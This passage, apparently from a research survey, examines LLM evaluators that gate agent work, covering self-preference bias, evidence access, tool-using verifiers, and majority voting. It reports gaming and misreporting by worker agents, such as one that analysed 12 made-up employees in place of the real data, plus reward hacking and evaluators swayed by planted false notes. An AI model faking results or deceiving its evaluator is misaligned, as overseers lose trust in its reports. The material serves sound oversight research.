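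We also can't calculate a gate's error rates from these scores. Every item contained planted errors, so there was no correct work for a reviewer to reject. On average, the reviewer in a new session listed 4.5 problems per item, and 3.1 of them matched no planted error. A gate that rejected work whenever a reviewer listed a problem would probably reject nearly everything, so a gate needs a rule for which problems are serious enough to block the work.

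### Scoring work and searching it

Khullar and colleagues found a large benefit from a new session, but Song found almost none. This may be partly because the researchers asked the evaluator to do different things.

A rating leaves room for leniency, because an evaluator can notice a fault and still give the work 8 out of 10. The evaluator built by Anthropic's engineer was lenient in this way in its early runs. A new session can remove some of that leniency. Song's prompt asked for a list of errors rather than a rating, under five headings that included factual accuracy and missing content. Even a lenient reviewer had to produce findings, so the main limit was how many errors it could detect. A new session of the same model has the same knowledge and gaps as the old one.

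The same limit would explain why the StateAct evaluator approved wrong figures despite its fresh context. This is a conjecture, because neither Khullar and colleagues nor Song asked for both a rating and a list of faults for the same work. Song's experiment also had only 30 items, so it could easily have missed a moderate advantage.

A fresh session reviewed Song's manuscript and found 15 errors, including figures in the abstract that contradicted the tables, but it missed that 7 of the 15 references had invented or incorrect author names. Another fresh session found these when Song asked it to check the references. Since both sessions were fresh, the improvement probably came from the instruction.

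### Telling the evaluator who wrote the work

Even in a new session, a designer can tell the evaluator that it wrote the patch. Khullar and colleagues tested this with insecure patches, telling the model that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote it. Each model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale across these conditions. Placing the patch in the model's own turn changed the ratings much more.

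In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, then rated one another's selections for qualities such as originality and coherence. Because no model wrote any text, writing style could not reveal who had made a selection. The researchers labelled selections "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely. Selections labelled as the model's own scored an average of 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than those labelled as another model's. Who had actually made the selection had no measurable effect.

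Most judges raised the scores of work labelled as their own and lowered the scores of work labelled as another model's, but Claude Opus 4.7 did only the first and GPT-5.5 only the second. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by about 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered its feasibility score.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. A shift of 0.43 points is about 7% of the range of a seven-point scale, and half a point is 5% of the range from 0 to 10. Khullar and colleagues could reasonably call a shift of that size small beside the effect of conversational position, while Chae and colleagues had no larger effect to compare it with. The studies also used different material. A judge can point to the defect in an insecure patch, but the originality of a story idea is a matter of taste, so a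 label can influence its score more. Chae and colleagues did not test tasks with a verifiable right answer.

For a gate, the safe choice is to withhold the author's name from the evaluator, which doesn't need it to check whether an empty password still works. A pull request usually displays its author, so a designer who passes the whole page to the evaluator also passes on the name.

### Preference for its own text and its family's

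A judge may favour a model's work even when the work is unlabelled and the judge hasn't seen the conversation that produced it. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to prefer its own output to equally good output from other models. Family preference is the same tendency towards output from models in the same series, such as when a large Qwen model judges a small one. Both are hard to measure, because a strong model that prefers its own answers may be right that they are better.

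*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly an obvious test for family bias can mislead. A judge from each of four open-weight families (models that anyone can download), Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, chose between pairs of answers from all four. No judge saw its own answers. The test checks whether, for example, the Qwen judge picks Qwen answers more often than other families' answers. By that test Qwen looked strongly biased and Yi hardly at all, but the bias scores mostly followed the quality of each family's answers, with a correlation of 0.95.

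The corrected measure looks at one family's answers and compares the judges. If *P*(*j*, *c*) is the average support that judge *j* gives to answers from family *c*, the preference of family *f* is

*P*(*f*, *f*) − the average of *P*(*j*, *f*) over the other three judges.

The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers an average support of 0.620, while the other judges gave the same answers 0.544, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. Judges from all four families preferred their own family's answers, by margins ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. The preference persisted when Awuni and colleagues used human verdicts to control for answer quality.

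Familiar wording may explain much of the family effect. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to each judge and found that text from the judge's own model family was about twice as predictable per token. Accounting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, although they caution that this doesn't establish a cause.

Chae and colleagues also tested their judges without labels. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores, but the preference disappeared after the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. The researchers consider this evidence against the familiarity explanation, because each model's selections had a recognisable pattern. But the sentences all came from a common list, so if familiarity works through wording,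 the design would have removed it, and the two results would be compatible.

A more capable judge isn't necessarily less biased toward its own answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other models had scored as practically equal. It measured how often each judge chose its own answer, against a baseline from comparisons that left its answers out. More capable judges were no less biased on the whole, and by some measures were more biased. The bias fell by 31.5% on average when judges compared the answers on separate qualities rather than overall. The measurement relies on language models to decide which answers are equal, though human experts agreed with their decisions in 79.8% of a set of deliberately difficult cases.

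Most completion gates check one piece of work against criteria, so a judge's preference between two answers is weak evidence of a gate's false acceptance rate. That preference matters more when a worker makes several attempts and a judge picks the best. The order of the answers may then be a bigger problem than their origin. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. The judges were weak 2024 models that matched the human consensus only 57.1% of the time, and current models may do better.

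### What the second model finds

A different model may also notice different faults. Song's October paper added three reviewers to the earlier experiment: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each reviewed the same 30 items in new sessions, three times with the original request and three times without it. With the earlier reviews, the experiment had ten conditions and 900 sessions.

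No single reviewer from another company was significantly better than a new session of Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, 32.3% against 28.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0% or 27.0% depending on whether it saw the request. The difference appeared when Song combined two reviews and counted the planted errors that at least one of them had found:

| Two reviews, each in a new session and without the request | Planted errors found |
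|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6 twice** | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| **Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4** | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

The mixed pair found 21 more errors than the Claude pair with the same number of reviews, a statistically significant difference. Both models in the mixed pair found 35 of its 85 errors, and only one model found each of the other 50. These figures come from the first of three runs, which was also Claude's best. Across the runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and Claude pairs found between 30.0% and 42.7%.

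However, this comparison doesn't establish that the benefit comes from using two different models, because GPT-5.4 may just be the better reviewer. On the 29 items where all GPT-5.4 sessions worked, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, which isn't a significant difference. GPT-5.4 may also have had access to the answer key, because it ran in an agent program that could read files in its working directory, and Song doesn't know which directory that was. None of its findings mention the key, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out access.

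Song also tried the comparison on ReaLMistake, an older public collection of errors in model responses, using other researchers' existing reviews. Replacing one of two same-model reviews with one from another model changed the share of errors found by 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. Where a mixed pair found more errors, it also raised more false alarms, so it may only have been stricter.

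Which reviewer does best seems to depend on the kind of work. On the tutorials, every model from another company scored higher than every version of the Claude review (F1 of 30.1–42.1% against 17.4–24.5%). On code, the new Claude session came first with 40.7%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 37.2%. Song didn't test these differences for significance, but they could still be a reason for a team to try a second model on documentation before trying one on code.

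A second model brings its own false alarms. The other companies' models reported some findings that matched no planted error. Song sorted these by keyword and attributed 9.4% of them to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. Most often, the reviewer claimed that a tool or feature in the text didn't exist. An evaluator that has never come across a recent software library could reject correct work that uses it.

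Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of planted errors found from 56.7% to only 58.0%. The first two reviewers together also found fewer errors than they would have if their misses were independent, and correlated misses like these limit panels of judges.

### What a fresh reader does not know

An evaluator in a fresh context doesn't see the worker's justifications, whether good or bad. Song compares it to a human reviewer who doesn't know why the author wrote an ambiguous line or left a section out, and must judge what is on the page. This is useful when the line really is unclear, but the evaluator may reject correct work if the worker had a good reason for the choice.

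Suppose the login agent finds that an old version of the mobile app still depends on an odd-looking check, and leaves it in place. A fresh evaluator would flag the check as leftover code to be removed. If the agent then removed it, the gate would have made the fix worse. Or the maintainer may have agreed during the conversation that blank passwords can wait for a later release. An evaluator with only the original bug report would still require the fix to handle them.

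Some tasks also leave their evidence of completion in the history. The six RUIBench tasks on which the judge rejected many true completions include playing a tune and identifying an acid. The worker had been present throughout, but the judge had only the last frames, which don't show whether the robot played the right notes.

A completion gate has to catch work that is sound but isn't what the user wanted, so the evaluator needs to see the original request. In Song's tests, withholding the request raised F1 by 2.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and made no real difference for GPT-5.4. These gains are weak grounds for telling an evaluator as little as possible. Song didn't test the changes for significance, and the gain for Flash shrinks to 0.9 points if failed sessions count as reviews with no findings. Many of the planted errors were also wrong regardless of the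 request, such as a business-day calculator that counts Saturdays.

One way to keep the history is to move both the transcript and the action into a new context, as Khullar and colleagues suggest, so that the model reads them as material from a user and not as its own earlier turns. They didn't measure how well this works with long transcripts, and the evaluator would again read all the worker's arguments that it succeeded. The worker could instead write a short note explaining its unusual choices, though a wrong or misleading note can also lead an evaluator to accept bad work. For the login fix, the maintainer could add the two exceptions to the written criteria, so that the evaluator gets the reasons for them from someone with the authority to grant them.

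## What the evaluator is shown and what it can check

An evaluator can find only errors that leave evidence in the material it receives. The designer of the login gate could give the evaluator the criteria along with the worker's final message, the full transcript, the finished files, or a running copy of the application with tools to test it.

### Four kinds of evidence

| The evaluator receives | Errors it can find | Errors that stay hidden |
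|---|---|---|
| **Final message only** | The worker admits a gap or leaves out part of the request | Any false statement that sounds plausible |
| **Full transcript** | Tests failed or never ran; the worker edited unrelated code or switched off the security scanner | Faults in anything the worker never looked at, such as whether the application loads the edited file |
| **Finished files** | The code ignores a case, such as a password of one space; a claimed change is missing | How the application behaves when it runs; actions that left no mark on the files |
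| **Live environment with tools** | An empty password still works; the fix breaks another page | Faults the evaluator doesn't think to test; forbidden actions that the worker later undid |

The final message is the weakest evidence because the worker writes it. The airline agent that reported a $686 refund could easily pass a gate that checked only that message.

A transcript adds the output of tools, which is harder for the worker to get wrong. But it covers only what the worker chose to look at, so if the worker never tried the login page, the transcript doesn't show how the page behaves. The transcript is still the best place to find actions the worker had no authority to take, so a gate for policy-compliant completion needs it even when the evaluator can also inspect the result.

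An evaluator that is given the finished files can read the fix without relying on the worker's description. It still has to predict what the code will do, and the files may not show that the worker sent an email or made a payment.

A live environment lets the evaluator test such predictions. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa et al., 2026) describes a worker that had to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees. It built its own tables with 12 made-up employees and analysed those instead. The results were well formed and followed the classification rules. An evaluator discovered the substitution by counting the rows in the real tables.

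### An evaluator with tools

An evaluator that can run code, query databases and open files is often called an Agent-as-a-Judge, after a 2024 paper of that name. Much like the worker, it proceeds step by step, choosing a check, reading the result and deciding what to check next until it gives a verdict.

AJ-Bench is a 2026 benchmark for such evaluators, with recorded agent runs on databases, file systems and web research. Brown and colleagues gave four models the full transcripts and tools to inspect the results. Each model judged every run three times, and its majority verdict agreed with the ground truth this often:

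| Evaluator | Databases | File systems | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 74% | 83% | 72% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 57% | 59% | 69% |
| **GPT-OSS-120B** | 55% | 67% | 70% |

Even with tools, the best of these evaluators was wrong on 17% to 28% of runs. The figures don't separate false acceptances from false rejections. The evaluators used models older than Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which Bai and colleagues tested on robot tasks, so newer evaluators may do better.

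### A verdict that no model can award

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, compared a tool-using evaluator with one that reads only transcripts. Their system divides the evaluation among six model roles, each in its own session, and an ordinary program that coordinates them:

1. The program collects the task, the record of the run, the final answer and the finished files, plus a snapshot of the starting state if one exists.

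2. An extractor turns the run into a graph of claims, with links showing which claims depend on others. For the login fix, "the new check rejects empty passwords" might depend on "the application loads this file". Claims about what happened point to particular tool calls in the record, so they don't rest on the worker's summary.

3. A compiler turns each claim into conditions to check, marking each as required or advisory. For the final claim, that the task is done, it sees only the task and information about the starting state. The worker therefore can't narrow the goal to "the existing tests pass".

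4. A critic attacks the conditions. It looks for a situation in which they all hold but the claim is false, or in which the claim is true but a condition fails. The compiler repairs the list, and if an objection still stands after the last round, the claim stays unverified.

5. For each condition, one model proposes a check, another runs it, and a third reviews the evidence and may order a rerun.

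6. The program computes the verdict from the reviewed evidence.

The rules for the final claim are fixed:

| Verdict | When the program gives it |
|---|---|
| **Verified** | Every condition holds on conclusive evidence, some of it from the final state |
| **Supported** | Every condition holds, but some of the evidence is limited |
| **Partial** | Nothing required has failed, but a check could not run or the work breaks an advisory condition |
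| **Unverified** | A check or its review failed, or all the evidence comes from the record of the run |
| **Refuted** | Conclusive evidence shows that the work breaks a required condition |

No model can award a pass, and a crash or malformed answer never counts in the work's favour. But models still choose the conditions and judge whether the evidence is good enough. If the compiler omits the requirement that a blank password must fail, the program can pass a fix that accepts blank passwords.

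Sun and colleagues tested the system on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks with five recorded runs each. Only 36 tasks had both successful and failed runs, so only those tested whether it could rank a successful run first. It did so on 30 of them. The same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did so on 24 when it scored transcripts alone. In that setup, it scored 139 of the 180 runs between 0.45 and 0.55, so tiny differences decided the ranking. The best published transcript-only result on these runs, with another model, is about 28.

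The comparison somewhat favours the new system, because a task counted as a success if a successful run tied for first place, and a system with five verdicts probably produces more ties than one with a numerical score. The new system also took tens of minutes per run, whereas the transcript scorer took seconds per comparison. Because the systems were ranking runs, the results don't include a false acceptance rate for a gate.

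The verifier can also send counterexamples to an agent that is still working:

| Tasks solved | Agent alone | Agent with verifier |
|---|---|---|
| **FrontierMath (mathematics)** | 8 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| **Terminal-Bench** | 63 of 87 | 73 of 87 |
| **CyberGym (finding inputs that crash software)** | 37 of 50 | 45 of 50 |

In total, the agent solved 30 tasks only with the verifier and 9 only without it, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. But the verifier made runs about ten times as long. Sun and colleagues didn't give the agent the same extra time to work alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the verifier's method.

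The six tasks the system missed in the ranking test show where its design is weak. In two, it verified failed work after comparing it with something the worker had produced, such as a database the worker had repaired incorrectly. In two others, it read an instruction too literally and refuted the only successful run. One of those instructions permitted three Python libraries, and the system rejected a program for also importing `sys`, a standard Python module. In the last two, it couldn't run the decisive check.

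The system also found a fault that the benchmark's tests had missed. A program for computing a matrix's eigenvalues gave a wrong answer for a matrix with very large and very small entries. The verifier tried 4,083 matrices to find a counterexample. Sun and colleagues call the fault reward hacking, meaning that the worker exploited the tests. It could also be an ordinary rounding bug, although the worker had seen a similar failure in its own tests and submitted the program anyway.

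### What a shortened record costs

Evaluators don't always receive the full record. A log may show several tool calls as one step, a coordinating agent may pass on only what a sub-agent reported, or the system may cut early history to save space. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (Sheshanarayana and Goli, 2026) measured how many correct verdicts are lost when the record is shortened. Seven models judged 2,203 cases from four benchmarks, with the full record and with each kind of shortened record of the same runs.

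Grouping tool calls cost the evaluators 31.0% of the verdicts they had got right with the full record. Hiding a sub-agent's work cost 30.9%, and cutting early history cost 20.3%. These losses include wrong verdicts and cases with no usable verdict. The balance between the two depended on the evaluator's instructions, as the results for grouped tool calls show:

| Evaluator's instructions | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
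|---|---|---|
| **Give a verdict directly** | 15.8% | 0.7% |
| **Identify the evidence and assess whether it is sufficient, then decide** | 10.6% | 24.0% |
| **Do the same, then audit that verdict** | 9.4% | 39.9% |

Direct judging loses the fewest verdicts, but its losses are the most dangerous for a gate because a wrong verdict can let bad work through, whereas a gate that fails closed can send a case with no verdict to a person. An evaluator that could request missing parts of the record still lost 25.0% of verdicts.

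Restoring the hidden material recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts. In a follow-up, Sheshanarayana and Goli asked two models again without restoring anything, and this recovered 22.5% to 33.1% of the lost verdicts, so some of the measured loss is ordinary inconsistency. Restoring only the names of actions and tools recovered 34.0% to 53.9%, and restoring everything recovered 73.6% to 82.5%.

Much of the study is about questions other than task completion, such as whether one step was correct or a run was safe, so the percentages may not apply to a completion gate. Still, a gate that gives its evaluator a summary should keep the full log and let the evaluator open it. For the login fix, a summary such as "the sub-agent tested the login page" is a poor substitute for the test output.

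### Tests from an isolated session

An evaluator can also write tests that a program runs to determine whether the work passes. *OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach in a system that writes reusable instructions for agents without seeing the real tests for a task. An isolated model session writes deterministic tests from the task description, the environment and reference facts it can check independently, such as the number of rows in a public dataset. The session isn't given the worker's conversation, but its tests run on the state the worker leaves behind.

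Yan and colleagues compared the suite's verdicts with those of the hidden tests on 84 runs. Their percentages correspond to these counts, where "right" means that the hidden tests gave the work any credit:

| | Written tests pass | Written tests fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Work is right** | 33 | 8 | 41 |
| **Work is wrong** | 25 | 18 | 43 |

If a team used the suite as a gate on finished work, it would accept 58% of failed tasks and reject 20% of successful ones. Yan and colleagues consider its verdicts accurate enough to guide the writing of instructions, and the system's results improved with this feedback.

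The low catch rate is surprising because, in a sample of 15 tasks, a language model judged that the written tests addressed 120 of the hidden tests' 135 aims. But a test can address the right aim too loosely. For the login fix, it might check that an empty password produces an error message but not that the user stays logged out. If the model that wrote the tests misunderstood the task, its tests will also give the same wrong result on every run.

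### One false note from an expert

Brown and colleagues tested whether an evaluator with access to the evidence would still defer to someone else's opinion. They gave the four evaluators from the AJ-Bench table about 980 runs each, from AJ-Bench's three collections, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0. Each evaluator judged every run three times without a note and three times with a one-sentence note added to its instructions. The note stated that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and was confident about the result. It always contradicted the evaluator's own majority verdict and gave no evidence.

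The last column below shows each evaluator's accuracy if it receives the note only on runs it had judged correctly:

| Evaluator | Accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts overturned | Accuracy with false notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 47.0% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 66.8% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 54.9% |
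| **GPT-OSS-120B** | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 50.5% |

Opus 4.7 was the most accurate evaluator without the note and the least accurate with it. Brown and colleagues report that the note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, but results for single datasets ranged from 3% for Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-bench to 77% for Qwen on databases (36 of 47). Sonnet may be less resistant than its results suggest, because it produced the SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench runs itself and may have favoured its own work. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average.

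The evaluators went wrong in three ways:

- In over-trust, the evaluator reaches the right conclusion and then abandons it. One evaluator confirmed that all 200 customer records had arrived in a database and failed the run anyway, writing, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."
- In hallucination, it invents evidence or a requirement. A worker had sorted nine files correctly, but the evaluator decided that it must have done so in the wrong directory.
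- In under-investigation, it stops at the first sign that the note is right. When a note vouched for the analysis of 12 made-up employees, the evaluator made 11 tool calls instead of 30, never counted the real rows, and rated the work 95% complete.

Over-trust accounted for 67% to 75% of the two Claude models' overturned verdicts, while the other two models' mistakes were spread more evenly. These shares are approximate because three language models sorted the cases, with Opus 4.7 breaking ties.

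If the evaluator already has the right answer, telling it to investigate further may not help. The Claude evaluators gave way more often when they took more turns, although difficult runs could have caused both the extra turns and the giving way. The other two models gave way less often in longer investigations.

False notes of failure usually did more damage than false notes of success:

| Runs | Right work failed after a note of failure | Wrong work passed after a note of success |
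|---|---|---|
| **Databases** | 61% | 34% |
| **File systems** | 50% | 18% |
| **Web research** | 53% | 14% |
| **Terminal-Bench 2.0** | 28% | 5% |
| **SWE-bench Verified** | 21% | 36% |

The exception is worrying for software teams because the bug fixes in SWE-bench are the tasks most like the login fix. Brown and colleagues suspect that passing tests in those transcripts made it harder to persuade the evaluators that good work had failed. That alone wouldn't explain why the evaluators accepted so much bad work.

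The researchers tried four remedies on Sonnet 4.6. Since the note always contradicted the evaluator, it also corrected some wrong verdicts, and most remedies removed much of this benefit:

| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 18% | 30% |
| **One line telling the evaluator not to defer to stated verdicts** | 5% | 12% |
| **A checklist that requires evidence for every criterion** | 16% | 19% |
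| **Guidance drawn from the evaluator's past runs** | 8% | 13% |
| **A second pass that overturns unsupported failures** | 16% | 29% |

The single line worked best and adds almost no overhead, but Brown and colleagues wrote it knowing what kind of note the evaluator would receive. It might do less against a bias nobody had foreseen. The lost corrections are also less valuable than they look. Across the four evaluators, only about a third of corrections came from a new check the note prompted, such as looking up an archived copy of a blocked web page. In many of the others, the evaluator deferred to a note that happened to be right.

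### Keeping old verdicts out of a fresh context

In normal use, a completion gate produces judgments that later reviewers may see. A second-round evaluator may receive the first round's verdict, and a pull request may display an approval or a colleague's doubts. A new session protects the evaluator from self-attribution bias, but an earlier verdict can still influence it if the designer includes that verdict in the prompt.

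It is safest to withhold earlier verdicts until the evaluator has recorded its own. If a previous round found that blank passwords still worked, the evaluator can then be told to test a blank password. This keeps the useful part of the earlier review without telling the evaluator what the answer should be.

The wording of a note can change which errors an evaluator marks. Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 failed runs and a list of possible error types. When told in a note that the run contained every error on the list, the evaluator marked 65% of those it had left unmarked without a note. When told instead that a reviewer had flagged the errors and that someone should verify them, it marked 22%. Some of the extra marks may have been correct, so these figures measure how much the notes influenced the evaluator, not how often they misled it. In a related test, notes attributed to an expert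 had about twice the effect of notes attributed to another language model.

The worker's own claims probably call for similar care, but the experiment can't show how much harm they do because the evaluators had the worker's transcript both with and without the note. For the login fix, the gate could leave out the worker's sentence "all tests pass" and give the evaluator the log from the gate's own test run.

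### Rejecting code that meets the requirement

An evaluator can be too strict even without a misleading note. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) paired a correct solution with a buggy one for each of more than 700 small programming tasks from three benchmarks. Five models judged whether the code met the written requirement, without running it. They gave only a yes or no, a verdict followed by an explanation, or a verdict followed, if it was no, by an explanation and corrected code.

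The false rejection rates on HumanEval, one of the benchmarks, were:

| Evaluator | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| **Mistral Small 3.1** | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

Asking for an explanation made some models stricter and others slightly more lenient. Asking for a fix as well made every model reject correct programs more often than when it gave only a verdict, both here and on the larger MBPP benchmark. On MBPP, GPT-4o accepted 19 buggy programs and rejected 184 correct ones when it gave only a verdict. When it also gave an explanation and a fix, it accepted almost no buggy programs but rejected 451 correct ones. Few teams would accept that many false rejections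 unless a missed bug could do serious harm.

These results may not apply to an evaluator that reasons before it decides. Jin and Chen's prompts put the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation couldn't inform it. Asking for a fix may also suggest that the code is wrong. Most of the models are also old, and they couldn't run the program to check suspected bugs.

This last point may help explain why the evaluators in this study rejected so much correct work, while StateAct's evaluator accepted most of the incorrect work it checked. A short function is easy to read in full, and a model can always propose an input that might break it. Wrong figures in a long desktop task are much harder to spot.

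Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for false rejections. Of these, 48.2% cited a supposed fault in the program's logic, often without an input that would demonstrate it. Another 14.1% cited a requirement that the task didn't contain. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

A gate can require the evaluator to supply an input that reproduces the failure before it accepts a rejection. If the evaluator claims that the login fix accepts a blank password, it should supply the exact login attempt, and a program should run it. If the login is refused, the gate can dismiss the objection. An objection to readability can't be tested this way, so the gate should check that it is based on a written criterion and, if it is, leave the decision to the maintainer.

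## What a vote among evaluators adds

If one evaluator might overlook the flaw in the login fix, a designer can ask three and go with the majority. The classic argument for doing so is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. As Kohli (2026) explains in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, if voters decide independently and each is right more often than chance, the majority's accuracy rises toward certainty as the panel grows.

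For an odd number *k* of evaluators, each right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(*k*, *i*) *p*<sup>*i*</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*−*i*</sup>, summed from *i* = (*k* + 1)/2 to *k*,

where C(*k*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* evaluators out of *k*. If each is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time, a majority of five 94.2%, and a majority of nine 98.0%.

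The theorem requires evaluators to make mistakes independently. Once we know whether the fix is right, knowing one evaluator's verdict must not help us predict another's. Good evaluators will still agree most of the time because they are judging the same fix. A misleading comment in the code that fools all three evaluators breaks the independence condition.

The other condition, being right more often than chance, must hold for wrong work considered separately. StateAct's evaluator accepted 89% of the wrong work it checked. Three independent evaluators with the same acceptance rate would accept about 97% of it by majority vote, because voting amplifies the more common verdict.

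### Majority, unanimity and veto

Under majority rule, the gate accepts work if more than half the evaluators accept it. Under unanimity, all of them must accept. Under a single-veto rule, one rejection is enough to block the work. If every evaluator returns a yes or no, unanimity and the single veto are the same rule. They differ when an evaluator crashes or gives an unreadable answer. Unanimity then blocks the work, while the single-veto rule lets it through if no other evaluator rejects it. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, found that 9.7% of their evaluators' verdicts were missing or unusable, which is often enough for the difference to matter.

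Suppose three evaluators each have the error rates of the gate in the first section's table, accepting 20% of wrong work and rejecting 10% of right work. The table below compares the results if their errors are independent with the results if two of them copy the third's verdict with probability 0.39 and all three otherwise judge independently, which makes the correlation between any two evaluators' errors 0.39.

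| Rule | False acceptance, independent | False acceptance, correlated | False rejection, independent | False rejection, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One evaluator** | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **Majority of three** | 10.4% | 14.1% | 2.8% | 5.6% |
| **All three must accept** | 0.8% | 8.3% | 27.1% | 20.4% |

For example, if the evaluators' errors are correlated, the majority's false acceptance rate could be 0.39 × 20% + 0.61 × 10.4% = 14.1%. The 0.39 comes from Kohli's study of a language task and is only illustrative, since evaluators of agent work may share more or fewer of their errors.

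Majority rule lowers both error rates, while unanimity lowers false acceptances but raises false rejections. Correlation between evaluators' errors hurts unanimity most, making its false acceptance rate ten times what it would be if they erred independently. Adding evaluators doesn't fix this. If nine had to agree, they would still accept 7.8% of wrong work, because 39% of the time their verdicts all come from a single draw, as if there were only one evaluator. They would also reject 41% of correct work.

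If 70 of 100 tasks are right, as in the first section, a majority vote among correlated evaluators reduces the share of accepted work that is wrong from 8.7% to 6.0%, and requiring unanimity reduces it to 4.3%. Unanimity is worth requiring if the further reduction justifies redoing about ten more good fixes.

### How many votes a panel is worth

The effective number of votes expresses this loss in a single figure. Suppose each evaluator's error is 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, with variance *v*. The average of *k* independent errors has variance *v*/*k*. If each pair has correlation *r*, the variance is *v*(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*, which equals that of a smaller number of independent votes:

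effective number of votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

The three correlated evaluators in the example are worth 3/1.78, or about 1.7 votes. However many evaluators join, the effective number can't exceed 1/*r*.

Kohli applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, the answer chosen by a majority of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. The first five models alone were worth 1.96.

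All nine models chose the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was right on 90.9% of them. If the models' errors had been independent, unanimous answers would almost never have been wrong.

The panel was barely more accurate than its best member on this task and less accurate on three others:

| Task | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Prediction if judges were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
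| **Language inference (MNLI)** | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| **Language inference (SNLI)** | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| **Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI)** | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| **Choosing the better answer (RewardBench)** | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

More complex ways of combining the votes didn't help much either. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and, separately, estimating each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes. At best, these methods closed 11% of the gap between the panel and the prediction for independent judges. A third method, which gives less weight to judges with correlated errors, closed 21% of the gap on one task but did worse than a simple majority vote on another.

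Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. But on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. By a rough estimate, ten human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, so the items alone don't explain the models' low figure.

Judges from different companies are not necessarily independent. The most correlated pair in Kohli's panel was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the panel's worth fell to 1.93 votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering also lowered it, to 1.94.

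### More votes, worse verdicts

A panel can have a high effective number and still be inaccurate. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had five small open-weight models each judge pairs of answers with two different prompts, which made ten judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.206, so the ten were worth 3.51 votes. The researchers then compared several panels on the same 400 pairs:

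| Panel | Average accuracy of its judges | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ten open-weight judges** | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5** | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| **Six frontier and five open-weight judges** | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The ten weak judges have far more effective votes than the three strong ones, but their majority is much less accurate. Part of the accuracy gap comes from counting ties as errors, since 13% of the ten-judge panel's verdicts were ties. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number of votes measures how much independent information a panel contains and doesn't predict how often its majority is right.

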